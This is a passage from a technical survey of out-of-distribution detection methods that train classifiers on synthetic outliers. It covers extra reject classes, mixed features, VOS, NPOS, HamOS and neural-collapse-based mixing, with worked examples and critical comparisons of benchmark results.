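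The benchmark results call for some caution for the same reason. With CIFAR-100 as ID, CnC had an average FPR95 of 2.4% on a wide residual network, compared with 52.7% for OE and 46.0% for energy training, both of which used real outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CnC had 3.8%, OE 6.8% and energy training 3.3%. CnC therefore did better with a hundred fine classes than with ten distinct ones, which detectors rarely do. This would make sense if the extra class responded mainly to image quality, which has little to do with the number of classes. The OOD datasets also include the resized images of scenes and ImageNet objects in which Tack and colleagues found artefacts, and a network trained to recognise corrupted images may detect those artefacts especially easily.

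Hebbalaguppe and colleagues state that CnC needs no OOD data for tuning, but they chose α = 1 after comparing detection errors on images from ImageNet, LSUN and SVHN, which also supply the test sets. The type of corruption can also matter a lot. An extra class trained on images with Gaussian noise detected 78.6% of house numbers, while one trained on images with speckle noise detected 97.5%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the speckled images. A user could measure that diversity without outliers, but a comparison of two kinds of noise isn't enough to establish that more diverse images improve detection.

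There is little evidence on near-OOD images. A CnC network assigned extra-class probabilities of 0.877, 0.997 and 0.983 to pictures of a cougar, a tiger and a lioness. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few hand-picked images. The method adds no computation at test time, but it nearly doubled training time on TinyImageNet, from 5.5 to 10.4 minutes per pass through the data.

### Mixed features and generated images

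Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, make pseudo-outliers inside the network. Their method, PROSER, starts from a trained classifier and adds an extra output. It takes the vectors h_i and h_j that a middle layer computes for two images of different classes, and mixes them:

h̃ = λ · h_i + (1 − λ) · h_j

The remaining layers process h̃ as if it came from a real image, and its label in the loss is K+1. This approach assumes that unknown classes share properties with several known ones, as a wolf might with dogs and deer.

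PROSER also trains the extra class on ordinary ID images. For each image, it removes the logit of the correct class and trains the extra class to be the most likely of those that remain. For the dog photograph with logits of 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, the classification loss pushes the extra class's logit g below 10, and this second loss pushes it above 5. If the two losses have equal weight, they balance at g ≈ 7.5.

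This sets the threshold between the correct class and its closest competitors. If g stays at 7.5 for the wolf, the extra class gets a probability of 82%. But if g drops by 4 along with the wolf's other logits, the probability is 8%, the same as for the dog. The loss on ID images doesn't determine which of these will happen, so the network has to learn from the mixed vectors to keep g high between classes.

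Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to text in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*. An intent detector sorts requests to a digital assistant into categories, such as checking a balance or booking a flight, and should flag any that fit none of them. Zhan and colleagues mix the features of sentences with different intents and label the mixtures K+1. They also add real sentences from open-domain text collections, so the full method does use real outliers. These sentences are mostly easy to tell from the requests, while the mixtures are harder because they lie close to the known intents.

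Their detector needs no threshold because it flags a request whenever the extra class has the highest probability. When several intents are equally plausible, it can flag a request even if the known intents are more probable in total. For example, if three known intents have logits of 1 and the extra class has a logit of 1.1, the detector flags the request, although the extra class has a probability of only 27% and the known intents together have 73%. A threshold on p_{K+1} avoids this.

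Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, generate whole images instead. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The possible reconstructions form a surface in the space of all images, and the training images lie close to part of it. They generate one group of pseudo-outliers just off this surface and another on it but beyond the edge of the training data.

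Both groups are useful in principle. Images off the surface may teach the classifier to reject unnatural pixel patterns, while those beyond the edge should look more like plausible objects of an unknown kind. However, the experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose small greyscale images of digits and clothing are much easier for an autoencoder to model than photographs of animals.

### Does the extra output help?

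The pseudo-outliers in these methods could also be used in OE or energy training, both of which keep the K original outputs, so whether the extra output itself helps is a separate question. The four comparisons below all use real outliers.

*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compared an extra class with a loss that, like OE, trains the classifier to predict a uniform distribution over the classes for outliers. The training outliers were house numbers. (The text lists them as the ID data, but the results match a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with them as outliers.) The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

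| OOD images | Ordinary classifier | Extra class | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, used in training | 46.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 39.6 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| LSUN scenes | 40.7 | 5.6 | 34.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that an explicit class for outliers can overfit the outliers used in training. The discriminator inside the loss suggests that overfitting isn't the only cause of the failure. An AUROC of 5.6% means that the detector ranked nearly all scenes as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. A good discriminator would do the same if scenes look even less like house numbers than CIFAR-10 images do, and collecting more house numbers wouldn't change that. The ideal discriminator in the earlier example on a line failed in the same way.

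The choice of scores probably made the difference larger. For the extra class, Lee and colleagues used 1 − p_{K+1}, which ignores how clearly an image belongs to one class, while the uniform-target network used MSP. They also tuned the weight of the uniform-target loss, but the extra-class loss had no weight to tune. The networks were also weak, and even the ordinary classifier had an AUROC below 50% on all four datasets and an accuracy of only 80%.

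Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. They trained the extra class on 100,000 images from Tiny Images and compared their results with the published figures for OE on the same type of network. They calculated FPR95 with OOD inputs as the positive group.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the extra class lowered FPR95 from 12.1% to 0.1% on LSUN scenes and from 17.3% to 0.2% on Places365. With CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from 57.5% to 9.3% on LSUN and from 49.8% to 23.4% on Places365. The extra class and OE differed little on house numbers, where their FPR95 was 40.5% and 42.9% respectively. The extra-class result there varied by about 12 points between runs.

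The results on text were mixed. When the ID data were newsgroup posts, the extra class did better than OE on all five OOD collections. For a film-review sentiment classifier, it cut FPR95 on restaurant reviews from 11.3% to 0.1% but raised it on image captions from 33.0% to 70.9%. Thulasidasan and colleagues took most of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, so differences in training and in the choice of outliers may explain part of the gap on images.

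*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) offers a closer comparison. Its method repeatedly searches a pool of 400,000 real images for the 50,000 closest to the estimated boundary between ID images and outliers. Ming and colleagues kept the network and this selection method the same and changed the training loss and its matching score.

| ID data | FPR95, extra class | FPR95, energy loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.81% | 2.54% |
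| CIFAR-100 | 17.11% | 15.14% |

Energy training did better on both datasets, but the CIFAR-10 difference of 0.27 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.56 points across the energy-trained runs. On CIFAR-100, the difference was 1.97 points and the standard deviation was 1.16. The choice of outliers mattered at least as much. NTOM, an earlier method that also uses an extra class but chooses outliers only by the classifier's current confidence, had an FPR95 of 4.38% on CIFAR-10 and 19.96% on CIFAR-100.

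In the plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the extra class detected OOD images much better than energy training or OE. The ID data were images of apple leaves in five classes, and the training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. On the near-OOD set, which contained photographs of flowers, AUROC was 99.9% with the extra class, 95.2% with energy training and 82.6% with OE. On cars and textures, AUROC with the extra class was 100.0%.

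The study leaves this result out of its ranking because the extra class had access to labelled outliers, but OE and energy training used the same 1,600 images. A better reason to leave it out is that the extra-class network started again from ImageNet weights, while the other two were fine-tuned from the finished leaf classifier, OE at a much lower learning rate.

The extra-class network also used a separate sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax. This change alone, without any outliers, raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. With separate sigmoids, the probability of the extra class is σ(g), so it no longer depends on the known-class logits and is no longer linked to the energy score. The extra class becomes a separate outlier detector that shares its features with the classifier.

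These results may differ because the choice of outliers matters more than the extra output. The extra class failed when its only examples were house numbers, but worked well when they were varied images from the web or from ImageNet. The apple leaves were an especially easy case, because nearly any photograph of another object differs from a leaf in many ways. In the closest comparison, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two losses gave similar results.

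None of the four comparisons shows whether an extra class is the better choice when the outliers are synthetic. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that it is, and in one of their tests the CnC network accepted 151 of 10,000 house numbers while an ordinary classifier accepted 7,732. But the ordinary classifier hadn't trained on any pseudo-outliers, so the difference could come entirely from the training images. They do compare K outputs with K+1 on two-dimensional data, using CnC examples for both, and the extra class does better, but this is weak evidence about photographs. One concern is that pseudo-outliers made by a single recipe may be as uniform as house numbers, and a discriminator can learn to recognise the recipe.

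### One extra class or several

Putting all outliers in one class may seem strange because they have little in common. Thulasidasan and colleagues report an objection by Dhamija and colleagues (2018) that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of feature space.

The derivation at the start of this section makes the objection precise. A detector with one extra class flags a feature when g − log Σ_k exp(f_k) exceeds a threshold. In a standard last layer, every logit is a linear function of the feature. The log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex, so this difference is concave, and the features where it exceeds the threshold form a convex region. If the detector flags two features, it must therefore also flag every feature on the straight line between them.

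This is a problem when outliers surround the ID data. Suppose the feature is a single number, with ID data around 0 and outliers around −4 and 4. A detector that flags both −4 and 4 also flags 0, where most of the ID data lie.

Two extra outputs solve this. Let the known logit be 0 and the extra logits be

g_1 = 4x − 8.69 and g_2 = −4x − 8.69

When the ID data come from N(0,1) and there are as many outliers as ID examples, half from N(4,1) and half from N(−4,1), the combined probability of the two extra outputs is exactly the output of the ideal discriminator from the section on real outliers. It is 0.03% at 0 and 99.9% at both −4 and 4.

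A deep network with one extra class can get around the limit because its earlier layers can move both groups of outliers to the same side of the ID data, so that one convex region contains them all. The training loss encourages this for the outliers in the training set, but a new kind of outlier may fall outside that region, and then the extra class won't detect it. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge that the class might capture only data aligned with its weight vector, but argue from their results that this seldom matters in practice.

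PROSER allows several extra outputs and uses the largest of their logits as g. The flagged region is then a union of convex regions, one for each output. All the mixed vectors still have the same label, so nothing in the loss forces the outputs to specialise, and one output could end up with the largest logit for every mixed vector.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) also use several reject classes in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They train these classes on unlabelled real outliers, using the network's own predictions to assign each outlier to a reject class. Ming and colleagues found that this method, SOFL, had an FPR95 of 5.41% on CIFAR-10 and 19.32% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.38% and 19.96% for NTOM's single extra class. These results show no clear benefit from more reject classes, but the evidence is indirect because the two methods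 also choose their outliers differently. SOFL took 14.0 hours to train, compared with 7.4 hours for NTOM.

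## Sampling pseudo-features from low-density regions

A classifier's last layer takes only a feature vector as input, so it can be trained on sampled vectors of 512 numbers that don't come from any image. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *VOS* that sampling features is more tractable than generating images because features have far fewer dimensions. The 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image also depend on one another in complicated ways, which an image generator has to learn. The classifier has already turned each image into a short vector and placed images of the same class near one another, so a mean and a covariance matrix may describe each class reasonably well.

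The drawback is that the network may not map any image to the sampled vector. In many networks, each entry of the feature is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative. Suppose an entry has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for dog images. A Gaussian with these values is negative 16% of the time. If all 512 entries were like this and independent, the chance of drawing a vector without any negative entries would be about 1 in 10^38. A classifier could then learn to reject sampled vectors by their negative entries, without learning to tell wolves from dogs.

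Nobody can look at a pseudo-feature and tell whether it represents a wolf, a blurry dog or nothing at all. A pseudo-feature also enters the network just before the last layer, so its loss can't directly train the earlier layers, which turn images into features. Those layers learn only from ID images.

### VOS: a Gaussian for each class

Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) models the features of each class k in the same way as the Mahalanobis detector, as a Gaussian N(μ_k, Σ) with a shared covariance. It repeats these steps throughout the later part of training:

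1. Add the newest features to a queue for each class and remove the oldest. Each queue holds up to 1,000 features.
2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from the queues.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 vectors from N(μ_k, Σ) and keep only the least likely one.
4. Pass the kept vectors through the last layer and compute their energies.

For an ID input x and a pseudo-feature v, the additional loss is

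L = −log σ(−φ(E(x))) − log σ(φ(E(v)))

where σ is the sigmoid function and φ is a small network that takes the energy as its only input. The detector's score is σ(−φ(E(x))), the estimated probability that x is ID.

If φ(E) = E + 8, the dog and wolf from the first section, with energies of −10.007 and −6.007, get ID probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the wolf's feature were a pseudo-outlier, the two terms of the loss would add up to 0.25. Liu and colleagues' energy loss needs two margins, whereas here training φ determines where the boundary goes.

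Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, in which a network finds and labels objects in a photograph. With 20 everyday classes from the PASCAL VOC dataset as ID and objects from the COCO dataset as OOD, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 56.9% and 83.7% for the energy score of an ordinary object detector. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 33.0% to 24.9%, while classification accuracy stayed almost the same.

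They also compared their loss with an extra class trained on the same kind of pseudo-features, which the experiments in the previous section did not do. On the COCO objects, the extra class had an FPR95 of 65.3%, compared with 47.5% for VOS. On a driving dataset, the figures were 53.0% and 44.3%. The extra class also made the network slightly worse at finding and labelling known objects. The energy-based loss therefore worked better, at least for these pseudo-features.

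Another experiment changed how the outliers were made. These are some of the AUROCs, with PASCAL VOC as ID and COCO as OOD.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two objects blended as images (Mixup), better setting | 64.0% |
| Training features with added noise | 68.0% |
| Regions likely to be background | 77.3% |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise used directly as features | 86.0% |
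| VOS | 88.7% |

VOS gained 5.0 points over the energy score of the ordinary detector. Plain Gaussian noise, which uses no information about the classes, accounts for 2.3 of those points. VOS varied by 1.2 points between runs, so the remaining 2.7 points are probably real but not large. Several other kinds of outlier made detection much worse than using none.

VOS's results depend on its settings. Shortening the queue from 1,000 features to 50 lowered the AUROC from 83.4% to 77.0%. Adding the outlier loss at training step 2,000 of 18,000, instead of step 12,000, lowered it to 78.6%, probably because the early features didn't yet separate the classes well. Du and colleagues ran these tests on PASCAL VOC images with speckle noise, which kept the test outliers out of the tuning. But these images still show known classes, so tuning on them may favour detectors that reject known objects under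 covariate shift.

### How far out is the tail?

In one dimension, the least likely of 10,000 Gaussian draws lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, far outside most of the data. Features have many more dimensions, so most draws lie at similar distances from the mean and the least likely one stands out much less.

Suppose the features of dogs follow a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, with each direction measured in units of its own standard deviation. The squared distance of a draw from the mean is then the sum of 512 squared standard normal variables. This sum averages 512, so a typical draw lies about √512 ≈ 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and about 95% of draws lie between 21.2 and 24.0. Almost no draws fall near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume.

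A one-in-10,000 draw has a squared distance of about 640, so it lies 25.3 standard deviations from the mean. This is only 12% farther than a typical dog's feature vector, although the density there is lower by a factor of about 10^28. VOS labels vectors at this distance as outliers, but if the model were correct, about five of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have features at least this far from their class mean.

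The extra 12% is also spread over all directions, so in any single direction the pseudo-outliers have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 1 for the dogs. Two random dogs are about 32.0 apart, while a pseudo-outlier and a random dog are about 33.9 apart, or 6% more.

A wolf's feature vector could be quite different from these. Suppose it resembles a dog's in 511 directions and differs by six standard deviations in the last one, perhaps the one that records leg length. Its distance from the mean is about √(511 + 36) = 23.4, less than that of the pseudo-outliers. A Mahalanobis threshold that accepts 95% of dogs would be 23.8, so it would accept the wolf too. A detector that used only the last direction would catch the wolf easily, but almost none of the pseudo-outliers would train a detector to rely on that direction.

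The geometry also makes it hard to separate the pseudo-outliers from the dogs by energy. When the dog logit is well above the others, the energy score is nearly equal to it, and that logit depends on only one direction in feature space. If the dog logit has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for the dogs, it has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 2.24 for the pseudo-outliers. The energy score would then have an AUROC of 50%. Even if φ learned to flag both unusually high and unusually low energies, its AUROC would be only about 54%.

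If the Gaussian model held exactly, VOS would therefore learn very little from its outliers. The method may work partly because the model is wrong. For example, if dogs scatter 30% less than the shared covariance implies, their features lie at a distance of about 15.8, while their pseudo-outliers still lie at 25.3, well outside the class. I inferred this explanation from the geometry, but it is consistent with the good results from plain Gaussian noise.

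The geometry also suggests that VOS samples more than necessary. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, each round uses about 51 million random numbers to produce ten pseudo-outliers. Under the Gaussian model, direction and distance are independent, so drawing one vector per class and moving it out to a distance of 25.3 would give practically the same result.

### NPOS: noise around isolated features

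Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, drop the Gaussian model of the classes. Their method, NPOS, assumes only that a large distance to the k-th nearest neighbour indicates a low density of ID features. It works as follows:

1. Keep a queue of recent features for each class, and measure the distance from each feature to its k-th nearest neighbour after scaling them to length 1.
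2. Select the features with the largest distances as boundary features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each boundary feature several times.
4. From the noisy copies of each boundary feature, keep the one with the largest distance to its k-th nearest training feature.

This one-dimensional example omits the scaling. The training features are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and k = 2. The feature at 1.0 is 0.8 from its second-nearest neighbour, while the others are at most 0.2 from theirs, so 1.0 is the boundary feature. If adding noise to it produces copies at 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, their distances to the second-nearest training feature are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, so NPOS keeps the copy at 1.5.

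Tao and colleagues define "boundary" features fairly broadly. When they trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, they selected 200 of the 600 features in each queue as boundary features. They also set k to 300, so the distance measures how far a feature is from a large share of a class's stored features, not just from its closest neighbours.

NPOS is derived from rejection sampling, which draws candidates from a distribution and keeps only those that meet a condition. The ideal version draws candidates from the estimated ID density p_in and keeps a candidate v if p_in(v) < β. The resulting outliers follow the ID distribution restricted to its rarest features. A perfect discriminator trained on them would learn the boundary p_in = β, so NPOS has the same ideal boundary as a density detector. As the section on real outliers explained, such a detector fails if wolves fall where ID features are common.

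A pseudo-outlier stays close to its boundary feature only if the noise is small relative to the feature's length. With σ² = 0.1, the setting for training from scratch, a typical noise vector in 512 dimensions has length √51.2 ≈ 7.2 and is nearly perpendicular to the feature. Adding it turns a feature of length 20 by about 20°, but a feature of length 1 by about 82°. In the second case, the pseudo-outlier is mostly noise.

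Tao and colleagues found that detection changed little for moderate values of σ² but became worse when σ² was very large. They attribute the decline to overlap between the pseudo-outliers and ID data. In hundreds of dimensions, large noise seems more likely to move the vectors so far from the data that they become too easy to recognise. However, *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to train a classifier that learns new classes over time, reports that NPOS can produce vectors inside the training data. This could happen if distance is measured only to features of the same class, because a noisy dog feature that lands among cats is still far from other dogs.

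NPOS trains a small network φ to separate features of ID images from pseudo-outliers. Unlike the φ in VOS, which receives only the energy, it receives the whole feature and can use every direction in feature space. A second loss pulls the features of each class towards a prototype. At test time, the detector computes a softmax over the similarities to the prototypes and takes the largest probability as the score. It doesn't use φ, so the pseudo-outliers can affect the score only by changing how the feature extractor represents ID images.

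In their main experiment, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100 ImageNet classes. CLIP had already learned from a broad range of images and their captions, so this experiment didn't rely on ID data alone. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for MSP. Training took 30.8 minutes for NPOS and 30.0 minutes for VOS.

NPOS also did well without pretraining. These are average FPR95s for networks trained from scratch, including the best post-hoc score in each comparison.

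| ID data | Best post-hoc score | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 27.9% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.8% | 68.2% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50.1% | 57.0% | 31.1% |

NPOS did clearly better on average, but it trained for 500 passes through the data, while the networks behind the post-hoc scores trained for 100. It also did much worse than VOS on Places365 with CIFAR-100 as ID, accepting 80.4% of the scenes compared with 30.0%. NPOS hardly changed the accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (72.6%, compared with 73.0% for an ordinary classifier), but accuracy doesn't measure whether the detector accepts those images.

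### HamOS: moving away from the gaps between classes

VOS and NPOS start from individual classes. HamOS, introduced in the section on prototypes, starts its Markov chains halfway between two neighbouring classes. A wolf, for example, might lie between dogs and cats. Li and Zhang assume that the chains can find useful outliers by starting in these gaps and moving farther from both classes.

For two classes u and v, the average distance that guides the chain from a point z is

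P(z) = (d_u(z) + d_v(z)) / 2

where d_u(z) and d_v(z) are the distances to the k-th nearest stored vector of each class. The height of the landscape is U(z) = −log P(z), and the method simulates the movement over it in small steps. With a random momentum q, the total energy is

H(z, q) = U(z) + ‖q‖²/2

The method accepts the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). An exact simulation would keep H constant, so the method would accept every move. Errors from the step size cause occasional rejections.

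To keep pseudo-outliers out of the classes, a test estimates class probabilities at each position from the stored vectors and rejects the position if the largest probability is more than about 1.1 times the largest at the original midpoint. The test compares classes with one another, so it rejects positions that clearly belong to one class but doesn't measure how common ID vectors are at a position.

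The sampler only weakly favours positions far from the training vectors. Its target density is proportional to P(z), so a position twice as far away is only twice as likely. But most of the sphere is far from every class, so a chain that ran for long enough would spend most of its time in those regions. Li and Zhang use only five rounds and don't require the chain to converge, because they want outliers of varying difficulty.

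The printed settings for HamOS imply very long moves. For CIFAR-10, the vectors have 128 dimensions, so a random momentum has a length of about 11.3. With a step size of 0.1, each step turns the vector by 11.3 × 0.1 = 1.13 radians, or about 65°. The three steps of a move carry it about 194° around the sphere, slightly past the point opposite its start. The gradient that guides the sampler is too small to change this much. If the code follows the printed formula, an accepted first move takes the outlier far out of the gap between classes such as dogs and cats, and HamOS trains on much easier outliers than its starting points suggest.

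Li and Zhang also included VOS and NPOS in their comparison of briefly fine-tuned classifiers. The figures are average FPR95s, with standard deviations where the paper reports them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% ± 21.1 | 58.6% ± 1.5 | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% ± 0.9 | 51.4% ± 1.9 | 50.4% |
| HamOS | 10.5% ± 0.8 | 46.7% ± 1.4 | 44.6% |

On CIFAR-10, VOS did no better than the original classifier's energy score, which had an FPR95 of 41.9%. VOS also varied greatly in its results between runs, but on ImageNet it beat NPOS and came within 1.4 points of HamOS. The classifier kept more of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with HamOS (76.1%) than with VOS (74.7%) or NPOS (74.5%).

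Part of the difference comes from the losses that NPOS and HamOS use to shape the classes. CIDER, which has such a loss but no pseudo-outliers, did better than NPOS on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. HamOS adds its outliers to CIDER's loss, so its lead over CIDER is better evidence that pseudo-outliers help. Li and Zhang report that HamOS's outliers also improved detection when they replaced CIDER's loss with SimCLR or SupCon.

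The score made a larger difference than the sampling method. On ImageNet, HamOS had an FPR95 of 44.6% with its usual nearest-neighbour score and 25.6% with Scale, a post-hoc score that rescales the network's activations. Li and Zhang say HamOS takes about as long to train as VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet.

### Do Gaussian tails misplace outliers?

Critics of VOS often object that real features aren't Gaussian, so the low-density regions of the fitted distribution may be in the wrong places. Sun and colleagues found the Gaussian assumption false for their network, and Li and Zhang add that VOS can place outliers inside in-distribution clusters. These points don't establish how much fitting the wrong shape affects detection.

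Tao and colleagues tested the objection by combining VOS's sampling with NPOS's training losses, a method they call VOS+. They also ran NPOS with the ordinary classification loss instead of its prototype loss. Together with the original methods, these variants give four average FPR95 results on ImageNet-100 with CLIP.

| Sampling method | Ordinary classification loss | Prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
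| Gaussian tails | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

With the prototype loss, replacing the Gaussian tails lowered FPR95 by 9.3 points, which supports the objection. With the ordinary loss, the difference was only 1.3 points, although this comparison is less exact because VOS used its own outlier loss and score. Post-hoc scores on an ordinary fine-tuned network did equally well, with 19.3% for energy and 17.9% for the nearest-neighbour distance. In this experiment, neither kind of pseudo-outlier helped much unless the training also drew each class into a compact cluster.

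The advantage of NPOS was much smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS+, and both had an AUROC of 91.2%. NPOS did better on plants and textures, while VOS+ did better on both scene collections, by about seven points each. A single shared covariance should fit 1,000 varied classes worse than 100, so if poor fit were the main weakness of VOS, its disadvantage should have grown rather than shrunk.

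I think the objection is partly right, but the direction of the outliers matters at least as much as the shape of the distribution. Even with a perfectly fitted Gaussian, VOS would produce outliers only slightly beyond the training features and in random directions. NPOS replaces the Gaussian model but still adds noise in random directions. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always within about 5° of perpendicular to the direction from dogs to wolves.

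Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, choose the direction deliberately. They object that real anomalies often have a structure that samples from a simple distribution don't capture. Their method, GCOS, finds the directions that account for at least 90% of the variance in the training features and sets them aside. It then starts at a class mean μ and moves along a remaining direction v, in which the features vary little:

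z = μ + αv

GCOS chooses α so that the Mahalanobis distance of z lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances of ID features set aside for calibration. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian example, this range runs from 23.8 to 24.3 standard deviations. GCOS can put all of this distance into one direction, whereas VOS would spread a similar distance over all 512. The move may still be short in absolute terms because the features vary so little along v. If their standard deviation along v is 0.05, 24 standard deviations are only 1.2 units.

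This choice fits an earlier finding by Sehwag and colleagues that the directions with the most variance were the least useful for detection. Karzanov and Detyniecki report better near-OOD detection than earlier methods with the energy score. However, GCOS still describes each class by a mean and a covariance, so it makes assumptions about the shape of the data. Its outliers also differ from real ones because they match the class mean exactly in every direction except the chosen one, whereas a wolf's feature would vary in all of them.

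## Making pseudo-features by mixing or moving training features

VOS and NPOS have to estimate where training features are rare before they can sample a pseudo-feature. A simpler approach is to mix two training features or move one of them a short distance. This usually needs no density estimate, but it assumes that unknown inputs lie in a particular direction from the known classes.

### Mixing a feature with its nearest neighbour from another class

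Seifi and colleagues give the example of a driving system that knows pedestrians and vehicles but has never seen a motorcyclist. The feature of a motorcyclist may well fall between those two classes. They therefore mix each training feature f_i with the most similar feature f_j from another class:

v = λ · f_i + (1 − λ) · f_j

PROSER also mixes feature vectors from different classes, but it doesn't select the nearest one. Choosing the nearest vector avoids easy outliers, such as a point midway between a dog and a truck. The weight λ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3.

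Suppose a dog has the feature (1, 0) and its nearest cat has (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they are 53° apart.

| Weight λ | Pseudo-feature | Angle from the dog | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.40) | 26.6° | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | (0.98, 0.04) | 2.3° | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | (1.08, −0.16) | 8.4°, away from the cat | 1.09 |

At a weight of 0.95, training treats an almost unchanged dog feature as an outlier. In about 14% of draws, the weight is within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so the pseudo-feature is similarly close to an original feature. About 10% of all draws fall below 0 or above 1, some only slightly, which puts the pseudo-feature beyond the pair instead of between them.

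These extrapolated features may be more useful than they look, because an energy detector can mistake them for familiar data. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a dog's feature logits of 10 for dog and 0 for cat, and gives a cat's feature the reverse. The last layer is linear, so the midpoint has logits of 5 and 5. Its energy score is 5.7, well below the 10 of either animal, so an energy detector would already flag it. With a weight of 1.2 on the dog, the dog logit is 12, and the detector would score the pseudo-feature as more familiar than the dog itself.

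The projection head turns each pseudo-feature v_i into a vector z′_i and each ID feature into a vector z_j. For M pseudo-features, the loss that pushes the two groups apart is

L = (1/M) · Σ_i log Σ_j exp(z′_i·z_j/τ)

The closest ID vectors have the largest effect. With τ = 0.1, a dog at a similarity of 0.9 receives 98% of the push and a truck at 0.5 receives 2%. The loss doesn't pull the pseudo-features towards one another, so they don't have to form a single cluster. Seifi and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to the losses of their prototype method, PSupCon.

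The mixing rule doesn't scale the result back to length 1. If the code doesn't either, the projection head could recognise many pseudo-features by their length alone. That wouldn't help it with test images, whose features all have length 1.

Compared with PSupCon alone, mixing lowered the average FPR95 over ten OOD datasets from 14.5% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the gains and losses follow a pattern:

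| OOD dataset | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Places365 | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Textures | 14.1% | 16.6% |
| House numbers | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.6% | 8.1% |

Detection improved on the two datasets of similar objects and became worse on textures and digits, as expected if the pseudo-features mainly cover the space between classes. However, mixing lowered the average FPR95 only because of Places365. Without that dataset, the average would have risen slightly, from 13.1% to 13.4%. The result on Places365 also depends on the score, since FPR95 there was 27.2% with energy instead of the maximum logit. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, mixing left AUROC unchanged at 73.1%.

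Seifi and colleagues add the pseudo-features only in the last 50 passes of training, after 500 ordinary passes. They found that the pseudo-features became harder to distinguish from ID features during this final stage, and that training for too long could make detection worse. They attribute this to the classes becoming more compact. This explanation is puzzling because the midpoint between two compact classes should be easy to tell from both. Another possible cause is the choice of the nearest feature for mixing. If the network places an unusual dog among the cats, its nearest neighbour is a cat, and the mixture lies inside the cat cluster.

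### Neural collapse and mixtures near the centre

*BootOOD* describes a method that also mixes features of different classes, but trains them to lie closer to the centre of the feature space than ID features do. It relies on neural collapse, a regular pattern that often appears when training continues after a classifier already labels all its training images correctly. The pattern has four parts:

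- the features of each class shrink towards their class mean;
- measured from the overall mean μ, all C class means lie at the same distance m, and the angle between any two of them has a cosine of −1/(C − 1);
- the last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class mean;
- the classifier assigns each feature to the class with the nearest mean.

With ten classes, the angle is 96.4°, the same as between fully dispersed prototypes in CIDER. In the experiments, the pattern appeared after about 70 passes through CIFAR-10, 80 through CIFAR-100 and 100 through ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

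The method pairs features from different classes at random and draws the weight λ from a distribution between 0 and 1, so it never extrapolates. If both features lie at their class means, the distance r of the mixture from the overall mean satisfies

r² = m² · [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and a weight of 0.5, r is 0.67m. With a weight of 0.9, it is 0.89m. Every mixture is therefore nearer the centre than the class means, and training exaggerates this difference. The method sets several target distances ρ_1 to ρ_K, all smaller than the typical ID distance, and for each mixture v it adds the loss

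(‖v − μ‖ − ρ_s)²

where s is the number of the target. A small extra network also learns to predict s from the mixture, and another loss penalises mixtures that point in the same direction as any class's weight vector. The extra network plays no part in detection after training.

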